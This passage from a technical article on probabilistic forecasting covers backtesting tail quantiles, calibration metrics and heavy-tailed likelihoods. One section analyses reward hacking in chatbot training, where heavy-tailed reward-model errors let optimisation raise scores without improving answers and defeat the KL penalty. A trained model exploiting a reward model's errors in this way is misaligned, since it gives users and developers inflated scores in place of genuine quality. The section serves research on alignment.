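For the Student's t, detecting the Gaussian model's failure takes far fewer forecasts at the 99.9% quantile than at the 99% quantile, even though exceedances are rarer. In 820 forecasts, a correct model would average 0.8 exceedances and the Gaussian model 4.3, so three or more is a reasonable cutoff for rejection. At the 99% quantile, the Gaussian model's exceedance rate is only 50% higher than a correct model's, and it takes about 12 years of trading days to tell them apart. The 99.9% quantile is also more informative over a single year of 250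 trading days. Rejecting at two or more exceedances would detect the faulty model 37% of the time and reject a correct one 2.6% of the time, both better than with the five-exceedance cutoff at 99%.

However, such a test depends on two or three events, so one mistyped record could change the result. It also works this well only because the tail is so heavy. With 10 degrees of freedom instead of 5, the true rate at the 99.9% quantile is 0.31% and the test needs about 2,600 forecasts. When the standard deviation is too small, lower quantiles work better, because the error there is already large and exceedances are common. An analyst who doesn't know which fault to expect should choose at least two levels in advance and allow for the extra chance of a false alarm.

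Showing that a forecast is reliable takes more data than showing that one with heavy-tailed errors is wrong. If none of 1,000 outcomes exceeds its forecast's 99.9% quantile, the true exceedance rate could still be 0.3%, three times the stated rate, because a rate of 0.3% produces no exceedances in about 5% of samples that size. If the true rate is the stated 0.1%, an analyst needs about 9,700 forecasts for an 80% chance of concluding with 95% confidence that it is below 0.2%.

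These numbers apply only to independent cases. If every storm causes exceedances at ten weather stations at once, 30 exceedances contain about as much information as three independent ones. Adding stations increases the sample size but adds little power, and a test that ignores the dependence will reject correct forecasts too often.

### Using the sizes of the exceedances

A single count of exceedances ignores their size. Kratz and colleagues recover some of this information by counting at several quantiles together. With four levels, they divide the range above the 97.5% quantile into four bands that should each contain 0.625% of outcomes, then compare the observed and expected numbers in each band. A heavy tail puts too many outcomes in the highest bands even when the total above the 97.5% quantile is right.

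The table shows how often different tests detect a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, with the rate of false rejections in brackets. The first three rows give simulation results from Kratz and colleagues for likelihood-ratio tests. The last row is calculated from the binomial distribution, with cutoffs of two, three, four and five exceedances.

| Test | 250 forecasts | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
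|---|---|---|---|---|
| One count at 99% | 32% (11%) | 34% (7%) | 53% (8%) | 67% (5%) |
| Four levels from 97.5% | 16% (7%) | 27% (6%) | 46% (6%) | 77% (5%) |
| Sixty-four levels from 97.5% | 34% (6%) | 55% (5%) | 81% (6%) | 98% (5%) |
| One count at 99.9% | 37% (3%) | 48% (1%) | 76% (2%) | 98% (5%) |

The four-level test has more power than the 99% count only in the largest sample here, partly because the 99% count produces more false rejections in the smaller ones. A test with 64 levels does much better, about as well as a single count at 99.9%, and it doesn't require the analyst to guess where the forecast fails. A single count at the 97.5% quantile has only 11% power against this fault, even after 2,000 forecasts. Its power is even lower with 3 degrees of freedom, because the true 97.5% quantile (1.84) is below the Gaussian one (1.96), so a test for too many exceedances almost never rejects.

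With an unlimited number of levels, this likelihood-ratio test becomes one that Berkowitz (1998), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, proposed in an early version of a paper published in 2001. The analyst first converts each PIT value into the standard normal quantile for that probability. For a Gaussian forecast this simply returns the z-score. The analyst then chooses a cutoff c, such as 2.33 for the 99% quantile, and keeps the exact values above c but records every other value only as "below c". If the values come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood is

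L(μ, σ) = m ln Φ((c − μ)/σ) + Σ ln[φ((zᵢ − μ)/σ)/σ],

where m is the number of values below c, φ is the standard normal density, and the sum runs over the values above c. The test statistic is twice the difference between the highest value of L and L(0, 1), the value for a correct forecast. It approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so values above 5.99 reject the forecast at the 5% level.

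Suppose 250 Gaussian forecasts produce three z-scores above 2.33, namely 2.5, 3.4 and 4.2. The count is almost exactly as expected, so Kupiec's test does not reject the forecasts. The tail test gives a statistic of 7.4 (p = 0.025), because two of the three exceedances are much larger than a normal tail would usually produce. The best-fitting μ and σ show that the tail beyond c resembles that of a much wider normal curve, but they are not meant to describe the whole distribution.

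Berkowitz tested the method on simulated portfolios of stock options, with a risk model that wrongly assumed that option values change linearly with the stock price. With 100 observations, the tail test rejected the model about 90% of the time, while tests based on exceedance counts rejected it less than 1% of the time. It was harder to detect a model that ignored changes in volatility. A version of the test that used all the data rejected that model in only about 46% of samples of 250 observations, and the tail version did worse because it discarded useful information from the middle of the distribution.

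All these tests assume that the analyst fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who checks a live forecast every month and stops at the first significant result will eventually reject the forecast even if it is correct. A newer method avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets against the forecast. The bets are set so that, if the forecast is correct, a gambler who starts with $1 cannot expect to profit. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst checks, so the analyst can reject the forecast if the gambler reaches $20.

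Oestmann and Dickhaus (*On E-Backtesting*, 2026) calculated how much data this method needs to test forecasts of expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a quantile. They simulated a time series with changing volatility and Student's t shocks with 5 degrees of freedom, while the forecaster assumed normal shocks. At the 99% level, they recommend about 2,000 observations. At the 95% level, they needed 3,922 observations for a 70% chance of reaching $20, and more than the 6,000 they simulated for an 80% chance, because the normal and t distributions are so similar at that level.

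The method is weak at detecting exceedances that occur at the right rate but are larger than forecast. At the 99.9% level, 6,000 observations contain only about six exceedances. Even when the forecast understated the average excess over the quantile by a factor of 40, the chance of reaching $20 within 6,000 observations was below 70%.

### Exceedances that cluster

A forecast can have the right number of exceedances over a year and still fail badly for a week. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) criticised earlier work for testing only average coverage while assuming that the variance of the errors was constant. His test compares the chance of an exceedance the day after another exceedance with the chance on other days. The two are equal if the forecasts are correct.

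The analyst sorts pairs of consecutive days into four groups, depending on whether each day had an exceedance. The analyst then calculates the likelihood of the sequence twice, first with a single exceedance rate and then with separate rates for days that follow an exceedance and days that don't. Twice the difference between the log-likelihoods approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If four exceedances in 250 days fall on consecutive days, the statistic is 23.5, which is very strong evidence of clustering. The model would still be in the Basel green zone. Campbell argues that four exceedances in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread over the year, although only the eight would raise the capital requirement.

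With so few exceedances, the result can depend on one coincidence. If only two of the four are consecutive, the statistic is 4.1, still enough to reject. The test also misses other patterns. For example, it has no power if an exceedance makes another one likely a week later but not the next day. One alternative uses the time between exceedances, which should not depend on the length of the previous gap. In one comparison that Campbell reports, this test detected an inaccurate model 46% of the time, while the consecutive-day test detected it 28% of the time.

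An analyst can add the clustering statistic to Kupiec's to test both properties together, but if only one property fails, the joint test has less power than the test for that property alone. In an example from Campbell, the chance of an exceedance is 5% overall, but 20% after another exceedance and 4.2% otherwise. With a year of daily data, the clustering test detected the clustering 56% of the time and the joint test 50%.

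Clustered exceedances suggest that the model misses slow changes in the variance, so the analyst should improve the variance forecast before trying a different distribution.

### Checks based on the variance

Machine-learning studies often test uncertainty with averages of squares instead of exceedances. The simplest is the mean squared z-score,

ZMS = (1/n) Σ zᵢ²,

which should be 1 if the stated variances are right on average. Another is the relative calibration error,

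RCE = (RMV − RMSE) / RMV,

where RMV is the square root of the average stated variance and RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. It should be 0, and a positive value means that the stated uncertainties are too large. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) sorts cases into bins, often by stated uncertainty, and averages the absolute RCE across the bins. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), which covers models that analyse signals from optical pulse sensors, includes the ENCE among its metrics for predictions of continuous quantities.

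A ZMS of 1 does not indicate the shape of the tail. The scaled Student's t, uniform and Gumbel distributions from earlier all have an expected ZMS of 1, although their tails differ greatly. The Gaussian training loss has the same limitation, because for a given set of stated uncertainties it depends on the errors only through the ZMS.

The ZMS is good at detecting a wrong variance when errors are normal. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than stated, the ZMS needs roughly 300 forecasts for an 80% chance of detection, compared with 1,200 for a count of outcomes above the 97.5% quantile. Heavy tails reduce this advantage because they increase the standard error of the ZMS. For n z-scores with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ, the standard error is √((κ − 1)/n). With 1,000 forecasts, this is 0.045 under a normal distribution and 0.089 under a Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom.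 With 4 or fewer degrees of freedom, the kurtosis is infinite, so the formula doesn't apply.

Heavy-tailed z-scores occur in practice, even after calibration. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* examines nine sets of machine-learning predictions in chemistry and materials science, each with 2,040 to 13,885 cases and uncertainties that the developers had already calibrated. Student's t distributions fitted the z-scores well for most sets. The fits had between 0.85 and 20 degrees of freedom, and four of the nine had fewer than 4.

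The ZMS and RCE tests gave different results on five of the nine datasets. Three passed the RCE test and failed the ZMS test, and two did the reverse, though only narrowly. In one set of 3,836 predictions for perovskite materials, the ZMS was 1.23, which means the stated variances were too small. The RCE was 0.055, which suggests they were slightly too large, although this value was within the range expected by chance.

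The ZMS and RCE tests can disagree because the RCE gives more weight to cases with large stated uncertainties. Suppose 99 predictions have a stated standard deviation of 1 and a true one of 1.1, while one prediction has a stated standard deviation of 20 and a true one of 15. The expected ZMS is 1.20, which reflects the 99 overconfident predictions. The RCE, calculated from expected squares, is 0.17 because the single underconfident prediction contributes most of the average variance. In three of the five disputed datasets, removing the 5% of cases with the largest stated uncertainties brought the two tests' results closer together. In the other two, heavy-tailed errors were the main problem.

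Both tests depend on a confidence interval, which analysts usually get by bootstrapping: they resample the data with replacement thousands of times, recalculate the statistic each time, and use the spread of the results. Bootstrapping fails for heavy tails because resampling a sample with no very large errors cannot produce any, so the interval is too narrow. In simulations with 5,000 perfectly calibrated cases, 95% intervals for the ZMS became unreliable when the z-scores had fewer than 6 degrees of freedom. At 2.1 degrees of freedom, they included the correct value only 65% of the time.

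*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* recommends identifying such data in advance with a measure of skewness that a few outliers cannot dominate. The measure is the mean minus the median, divided by the average distance from the median, and it always lies between −1 and 1. It is about 0.64 for squared values from a normal distribution. If it exceeds 0.8 for squared z-scores, neither the ZMS nor its interval is reliable. For the RCE, the limits are 0.8 for squared errors and 0.6 for squared stated uncertainties. These limits come from simulations designed to resemble the nine datasets, so other data may need slightly different ones.

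A later collection of 33 materials datasets had the same problems. The ZMS and the RCE agreed on only 14 of them, even though the calibration method was designed to bring the ZMS close to 1. In one dataset, five very large errors raised the ZMS to about 820, but the bootstrap interval was so wide that the dataset still passed.

*On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) therefore proposes replacing the ZMS with the share of outcomes within 1.96 stated standard deviations of the prediction. One large error can change this share by only one case. For a Student's t with the right variance and more than 3 degrees of freedom, the share stays within half a percentage point of 95%, so the analyst can test the variance without knowing the distribution's shape. Of the 33 datasets, 18 passed, 5 failed because their intervals were slightly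 too wide, and 10 had tails too heavy or outliers too large for a reliable test.

This test is good for checking the variance but, for the same reason, very poor for checking the tail, as the earlier Student's t examples showed. Interval coverage is one of the most common checks on regression models, according to *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025), and 95% is a common level, so many models with heavy-tailed errors have probably passed this test.

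About two thirds of outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the mean, but all 33 datasets had more than that, including the 18 that passed at 95%, as one would expect with heavy tails and the right variance. The smallest dataset has 1,445 cases, so if the cases are independent, all 33 are large enough for a count at the 99.9% quantile to detect a Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom.

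## Choosing a distribution with different tails

If z-scores remain heavy-tailed or skewed even with a good model of the variance, the forecast needs a distribution with a different shape. This usually takes only a small change: the model outputs the parameters of another family of distributions, and training minimises that family's negative log-likelihood instead of the Gaussian one.

### The Student's t likelihood

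The Student's t is the usual first choice. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) calls it the preferred Bayesian option for regression with outliers. With r for the residual y − μ, and leaving out constants, the losses for one case are

Gaussian: log σ + r²/(2σ²)

Student's t: log s + ½(ν + 1) · log(1 + r²/(νs²)) + C(ν)

Here s is a scale parameter, ν is the degrees of freedom, and C(ν) = log Γ(ν/2) − log Γ((ν + 1)/2) + ½ log ν, where Γ is the gamma function. C(ν) matters only if the model estimates ν. The standard deviation is s√(ν/(ν − 2)), which is finite only for ν above 2. With 5 degrees of freedom, it is 29% larger than s, so dividing residuals by s gives z-scores that are too large.

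The Gaussian loss grows with the square of a large residual, and the Student's t loss only with its logarithm. Differentiating gives the pull of one residual on the fit:

| Parameter | Gaussian pull | Student's t pull |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | r/σ² | (ν + 1)r/(νs² + r²) |
| Logarithm of the scale | r²/σ² − 1 | (ν + 1)r²/(νs² + r²) − 1 |

For a Gaussian and a Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, both with a standard deviation of 1, the pulls are as follows.

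| Residual | On the mean, Gaussian | On the mean, Student's t | On the scale, Gaussian | On the scale, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.50 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.07 | 24 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.58 | 99 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.30 | 399 | 5.0 |

With a Gaussian, a case's pull on the mean grows without limit as its residual grows, whereas with a Student's t the pull rises only until the residual reaches s√ν, here 1.73 standard deviations, and then falls towards zero. This happens because the Student's t is a scale mixture of Gaussians, so a very large residual is evidence that the case had a very large variance, which makes it weak evidence about the mean.

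Suppose nine errors lie symmetrically around zero, at 0, ±0.2, ±0.4, ±0.8 and ±1.2, and a tenth is 10. The Gaussian fit has a mean of 1.0, close to the largest of the nine, while the Student's t fit, with the scale held fixed, has a mean of 0.05. If the tenth error were 100, the Gaussian mean would be 10 and the Student's t mean would be 0.005.

An outlier's influence on the fitted scale, s, levels off at ν but doesn't fall to zero. If 5% of records are absurdly wrong and the rest are normal, s is about 24% too large, however wrong those records are. If more than one record in ν + 1 is wrong, s grows without limit as the errors grow. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) noted that earlier research had concentrated on location and paid little attention to scale. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation*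 (2016) protects every parameter, including the scale, by assuming "super heavy" tails. A distribution with such tails has no mean. It can protect a fit from bad records but would forecast rare outcomes poorly.

Because both pulls are limited, a Student's t model can keep s near the value that fits ordinary errors and use ν to account for the rare ones. For errors with 5 degrees of freedom, it gets both the 50% interval and the 99.9% quantile right, which a Gaussian cannot do with any σ.

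Giving large errors less weight does harm when they are genuine and fall on one side. In the earlier example, where 5% of cases are centred on 3 instead of 0, the true mean error is 0.15. A symmetric Student's t fit with 5 degrees of freedom estimates it at roughly half that, so the forecasts would be too low on average.

### How many degrees of freedom

The data provide little information about ν, because most errors come from the middle of the distribution, where different values of ν give nearly the same density. With 1,000 errors, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.8 when the true value is 5 and about 2.8 when it is 10. *Quasi-Likelihood Analysis for Student-Lévy Regression* (2023) also warns that the maximum-likelihood estimate can become less stable as the true value grows. Estimating 1/ν is more convenient because the normal distribution corresponds to 1/ν =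 0 and the standard error is about 0.03 in both examples.

The estimate of ν, the Student-t degrees of freedom, can also be substantially biased in small samples, according to *Robust Regression with Student's T* (2026). The paper cites a 1989 recommendation to estimate ν in large samples and fix it in small ones. A Bayesian estimate depends on the prior for ν, which is not easy to choose. *Bayesian Estimation of the Degrees of Freedom Parameter of the Student-t Distribution* (2021) offers a faster sampling method for Bayesian estimation, but the method adds no information about the tail.

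The next table shows the effect of using the wrong degrees of freedom, ν. The errors follow a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The forecaster fixes ν in advance and fits the scale by maximum likelihood to a very large sample.

| Assumed ν | Outcomes above the 95% quantile | Above the 99.9% quantile | Above the 99.99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3% | 0.012% | 0.0003% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 0.05% | 0.003% |
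| 5 (correct) | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 5.1% | 0.20% | 0.035% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 0.30% | 0.076% |
| Normal | 4.4% | 0.52% | 0.24% |

The choice of degrees of freedom hardly matters at the 95% quantile. At the 99.9% quantile, if the true number is 5, assuming 10 understates the risk threefold, compared with fivefold for the Gaussian, while assuming 3 overstates it about eightfold. An error of one or two degrees of freedom, which is quite possible with 1,000 cases, changes the 99.9% exceedance rate by a factor of about two.

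### Other families

The Student's t is symmetric and can only have heavier tails than the normal. An analyst can often find a better family by using a quantile plot of the residuals and what they know about the outcome.

| Pattern in the residuals | Family | Far tail |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, with isolated very large errors | Student's t | Power law |
| Symmetric, somewhat heavier or lighter than normal | Generalised normal | exp(−\|r/λ\|^β) |
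| Two straight lines of different slope on the quantile plot | Two-piece normal | Gaussian, with a different width on each side |
| Skewed, with very large errors | Skew-t | Power law |
| Skewed and heavy, but without a power law | Johnson's SU | Between exponential and power law |
| Skewed, with tails that could be heavy or light | Sinh-arcsinh | Adjustable |
| Errors that shrink or pile up near a limit | Truncated, censored or bounded | Stops at the limit |
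| Two clusters, or a bump far from the centre | Mixture | That of the heaviest component |

The generalised normal distribution gives an error r a density proportional to exp(−|r/λ|^β). It is the normal distribution when β = 2 and the Laplace when β = 1, and it approaches the uniform as β grows. Under a Laplace distribution, an error has the same influence on the fitted mean whatever its size, whereas its influence grows with size under a Gaussian and eventually shrinks under a Student's t.

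A two-piece distribution joins two halves with different scales at the peak. The skew-t instead multiplies a Student's t density by a factor that favours one side. Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026), in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, write it as

f(y) = (2/s) · t(z; ν) · T(ξz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1), where z = (y − μ)/s.

Here t is the Student's t density, T is its distribution function, and ξ controls the skew. Far from the centre, the last factor approaches a constant on each side. With ν = 5 and ξ = 1, the constant is 0.975 on the high side and 0.025 on the low side, so a very high outcome is about 39 times as likely as an equally distant low one. Both tails still decay at the same rate, so a two-piece Student's t with separate degrees of freedom for each side may fit better for stock returns, where losses have heavier tails than gains.

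Johnson's SU and the sinh-arcsinh distribution both transform a standard normal variable z:

Johnson's SU: y = a + b · sinh((z − γ)/δ)

Sinh-arcsinh: y = a + b · sinh((arcsinh z + ε)/δ)

Every quantile then has a simple formula, since the analyst only has to insert the normal quantile for z. In the sinh-arcsinh family, δ = 1 and ε = 0 give the normal distribution, δ below 1 gives heavier tails, and δ above 1 gives lighter ones. The normal is therefore in the interior of the family, so the data can move the fit toward heavier or lighter tails. Four parameters don't guarantee a good tail. The earlier German electricity-price model used Johnson's SU, which has four, and still failed for negative prices.

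For an outcome with a limit, the choice between truncating and censoring the Gaussian depends on whether outcomes can equal the limit exactly. The earlier hospital forecast, with a mean occupancy of 95% and a standard deviation of 4 points, gives an 11% chance of exceeding 100%. Truncation removes that probability and scales up the rest, so the chance of an occupancy of 99% or more becomes 5.9%. Censoring assigns that probability to an occupancy of exactly 100%, so the chance of 99% or more stays at 15.9%. Censoring is the better description if the hospital is often completely full. If only the measuring instrument has a limit, the forecast should keep the full tail, and the training loss should treat each clipped value as "at least this much".

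A mixture suits outcomes with distinct regimes. Dumitrescu and colleagues forecast prices that can form bubbles, after which the price either keeps climbing or collapses. The predictive distribution can have two peaks, and a single predicted value falls between them, where the price is unlikely to be. They use skew-t components because a finite mixture of Gaussians still has a Gaussian tail. They restrict the degrees of freedom, ν, to between 2 and 100 and start training at ν = 5 with no skew.

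### Results with Gaussian processes and neural networks

Pion and Vazquez tested the generalised normal on Gaussian processes without noise. Such a model passes through every observed point, so its training residuals are all zero. They therefore removed each point in turn, predicted it from the others, and divided the error by the predicted standard deviation. The final forecast keeps the process's mean and standard deviation at each new point but replaces the normal distribution with a generalised normal fitted to these leave-one-out residuals.

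With so few residuals, many combinations of β and λ are plausible, so Pion and Vazquez sample combinations from the posterior distribution and choose one. Under a cautious rule, they take a combination whose variance is at the 90th percentile of the sampled variances. Under a calibration rule, they look for the combination whose distribution function stays closest to those of nearly all the others. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions with 4,000 test points each. The PIT gap is the largest distance between the distribution of the PIT values and a uniform one.

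| Test function | 95% coverage: Gaussian | Cautious rule | Calibration rule | PIT gap: Gaussian | Cautious rule | Calibration rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 88% | 93% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Ackley | 93% | 95% | 93% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Hartmann | 95% | 96% | 94% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Dixon–Price | 92% | 94% | 92% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Rosenbrock | 91% | 94% | 92% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
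| Branin | 100% | 97% | 95% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The new shape helped most where the Gaussian was worst. On the Hartmann function, the Gaussian's 95% coverage was exactly right but its PIT gap was among the largest, another case where the 95% interval was good although the distribution's shape was bad. Better coverage can require much wider intervals. On Goldstein–Price, the cautious rule's 95% intervals were on average about four times as wide as the Gaussian ones.

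These results cannot be used to assess the 99.9% quantile, because the models had 20 observed points per input dimension and the two-dimensional functions therefore supplied only 40 residuals. The tails of the generalised normal also always decay faster than a power law. Pion and Vazquez suggest a heavier-tailed family or a different selection rule for anyone who needs to model the upper tail.

For neural networks, *Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (2026) compared Gaussian, skew-normal and Student's t likelihoods on data with Gaussian, gamma and Student's t noise. It fixed ν at 5 because ν is hard to train alongside the other parameters. The paper favours the Student's t overall, but the Gaussian likelihood did best with 300 training cases and Gaussian noise. The earlier comparison of output layers for large pretrained time-series models is weak evidence about rare outcomes, because its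 Gaussian intervals tended to be too wide.

Dumitrescu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by testing their skew-t network in simulations where theory gives the correct predictive distribution or its moments. Of the methods they compared, it was most often the closest to the theoretical answer, with the clearest advantage in the tails. It also improved forecasts of US natural gas prices. But the method gives extra weight to extreme cases during training and recalibrates the result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the skew-t.

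### Reading an extreme score

The shape of the error distribution also affects what true value to expect when a prediction is unusually high. Suppose a quantity V is normally distributed across cases with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model gives each case a score U = V + X, where X is an independent error with the same standard deviation. The table gives the expected value of V for a given score.

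| Score | Normal errors | Student's t errors, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.3 |

When errors are normal, a higher score is always evidence of a higher true value. With Student's t errors, the expected true value peaks at about 1.5 and then falls as the score rises, because a score of 10 is much more likely to come from one huge error than from a true value ten standard deviations from the mean. The pull formulas explain this pattern. When V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the expected true value equals the average pull of the errors that could have produced the score, and the Student's t pull fades as errors grow.

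The estimate depends on which tail is heavier. If the true value V has the heavy tail and the errors are normal, a score of 10 means a true value close to 10. Andrade and O'Hagan credit Dawid (1973) and O'Hagan (1979, 1988, 1990) with conditions under which an analysis rejects either the observation or the prior expectation when the two conflict. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the analysis rejects neither, and a score of 10 gives an estimate of 5, which is implausible under the prior and under the observation alone. Most of this theory covers simple models, and O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) say in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* that the results do not begin to address models as complex as those in routine use.

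### Scores from reward models

AI developers meet this problem when they train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Selecting or training for high scores favours answers with high true quality V and answers with a large error X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about answers that score above a threshold t when V and X are independent. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of these answers approaches the overall average as t rises. If the tail of X is lighter than exponential and V has no upper limit, their average quality rises without limit.

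Training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers. Kwa and colleagues show that a heavy tail defeats this penalty. Suppose training raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Those answers add at least about c to the average score. The cost is roughly

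KL ≈ (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero while the gain in average score remains. If scores follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1, raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 increases the average by more than 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.014. With normal scores, increasing the average by 1 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5. The answers may be no better than before, even though their average score is higher.

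The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 chatbot-generated texts, though its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores on extremely improbable text. But earlier research had found that quality eventually falls as training pushes scores up. Independent light-tailed errors cannot explain that fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

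Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error depends on quality, V. V is a standard normal variable, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is otherwise zero. Every tail is light, yet high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle group. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 as the score rises. The limit is actually 1, because a higher V within that group still makes a high score easier to reach, but they are right that quality stops rising.

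*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) generalises this example. If the errors are normal but their standard deviation depends on quality, an extreme score most likely comes from the quality level with the noisiest errors. If that level is low, choosing the highest score is eventually worse than choosing at random. In a related example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), large errors go with low values of the goal, and a lighter error tail makes the goal fall faster. The tail therefore determines the outcome only when the errors are independent of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguished cases where further optimisation is useless from cases where it is harmful, and traced the difference to the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

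When errors are independent and quality has an upper limit, Gui and colleagues find three outcomes, one for each kind of pull. An extreme score implies the highest possible quality if the errors are normal, but only average quality if they follow a Student's t distribution. With Laplace errors, expected quality levels off between the two. For example, if half of all answers are correct (scored 1), half are wrong (scored 0), and the Laplace errors have a scale of 1, an answer with an arbitrarily high score still has a 27% chance of being wrong.

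Gui and colleagues simulated picking the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, picking from more answers eventually reduced quality in every setting. With 30 degrees of freedom, it never did within that range, although in theory it must with enough answers. Among 65 real combinations of task and reward model, such failures were rare, and all were in code generation. The researchers also caused this failure on mathematics problems by hiding the question from one reward model. Accuracy then peaked when that model chose among 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it chose among 256.

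Two other papers propose remedies. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. They prove that this limits the average score even for some heavy tails. The proof covers tails no heavier than exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K and θ are positive constants, so it excludes power laws. Limiting the score also doesn't guarantee quality. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail of the scores for each prompt and uses it to decide how cautiously to select. This requires no labelled answers, but we can't tell from the tail alone whether high scores come from quality or from error.

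### Whether a heavier tail is just another assumption

One can object, with some justification, that the Student's t is as arbitrary as the Gaussian. If the errors are normal and a forecaster fits a Student's t with the degrees of freedom fixed at 5, the forecast assigns a probability of about 1 in 130 to an outcome whose true probability is 1 in 1,000. In the electricity example, the 99.9% quantile would be 1,252 MW instead of 1,155 MW. This overstates the tail about as much as a Gaussian understates it when the errors follow a Student's t.

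A Student's t likelihood with an estimated ν can still fit data with normal tails, because the t distribution approaches the normal as ν grows. A Gaussian model instead fixes 1/ν at zero, whatever the data. Box (1979) argued in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* that statisticians should keep ordinary estimation methods and use more realistic models, rather than invent special procedures that resist outliers. By that standard, a Student's t likelihood is an improvement, because it states an assumption about the tails that held-out data can contradict. Box also warned against attending only to outliers and heavy tails.

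The objection is strongest beyond the range of the data. The distributions in the next table all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the last three also have the same 99.9% quantile. The mixture draws 95% of cases from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.89 and the other 5% from one with a standard deviation of 2.23.

| Distribution | 95% quantile | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
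|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 4.26 |
| Mixture of two normals | 1.56 | 2.42 | 4.57 | 6.40 | 7.88 |
| Johnson's SU | 1.57 | 2.66 | 4.57 | 7.03 | 10.2 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.56 | 2.61 | 4.57 | 7.50 | 12.0 |

With a thousand errors, a forecaster could easily rule out the normal distribution but could hardly distinguish between the other three, since only about one error lies above the 99.9% quantile. Any of the three would be adequate for a decision that depends on that quantile. But an error of 12 standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 100,000 under the Student's t and about 1 in 600 million under the mixture. A forecaster who needs a probability that small should report the answers from several families that fit the data equally well, because the range of answers shows the uncertainty better than any single answer does.

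## Scoring and training with attention to the tails

Developers usually train and compare forecast models by their average score over many cases. A distribution with flexible tails helps little if that average barely changes when the tail is wrong.

Two scores are especially common. The logarithmic score, or log score, is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is the outcome, so training on it is the same as maximum likelihood. The CRPS is

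CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Both are penalties, so lower is better. Both are also proper, which means that their expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution.

### How little a wrong tail costs

In the earlier example, a Gaussian forecast has the right mean and standard deviation, but outcomes follow the scaled Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom. Outcomes exceed the forecast's 99.9% quantile five times as often as they should, yet its expected log score is only about 0.05 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) worse than that of the correct forecast, at 1.419 against 1.372. Its expected CRPS is less than half a percent worse, at 0.5385 against 0.5360.

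Small differences in the size of the errors easily outweigh these gaps in average score. Suppose two models have errors with the same heavy-tailed shape, but the second model's errors are 5% smaller. If the second model issues Gaussian forecasts with the right standard deviation, it gets a better log score than the first would with a correct Student's t. On the CRPS, errors half a percent smaller are enough. An analyst who picks the model with the best average score would then pick the one that understates its 1-in-1,000 risk fivefold.

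The log-score gap between the Gaussian and the Student's t is also hard to measure, because about four fifths of it comes from the 1% of outcomes that lie more than 3.09 standard deviations from the mean. On an outcome 5 standard deviations out, the Gaussian scores 6 nats worse than the Student's t. The score difference has a standard deviation of about 0.93 per forecast, so with 400 forecasts the standard error of the average difference is as large as the gap.

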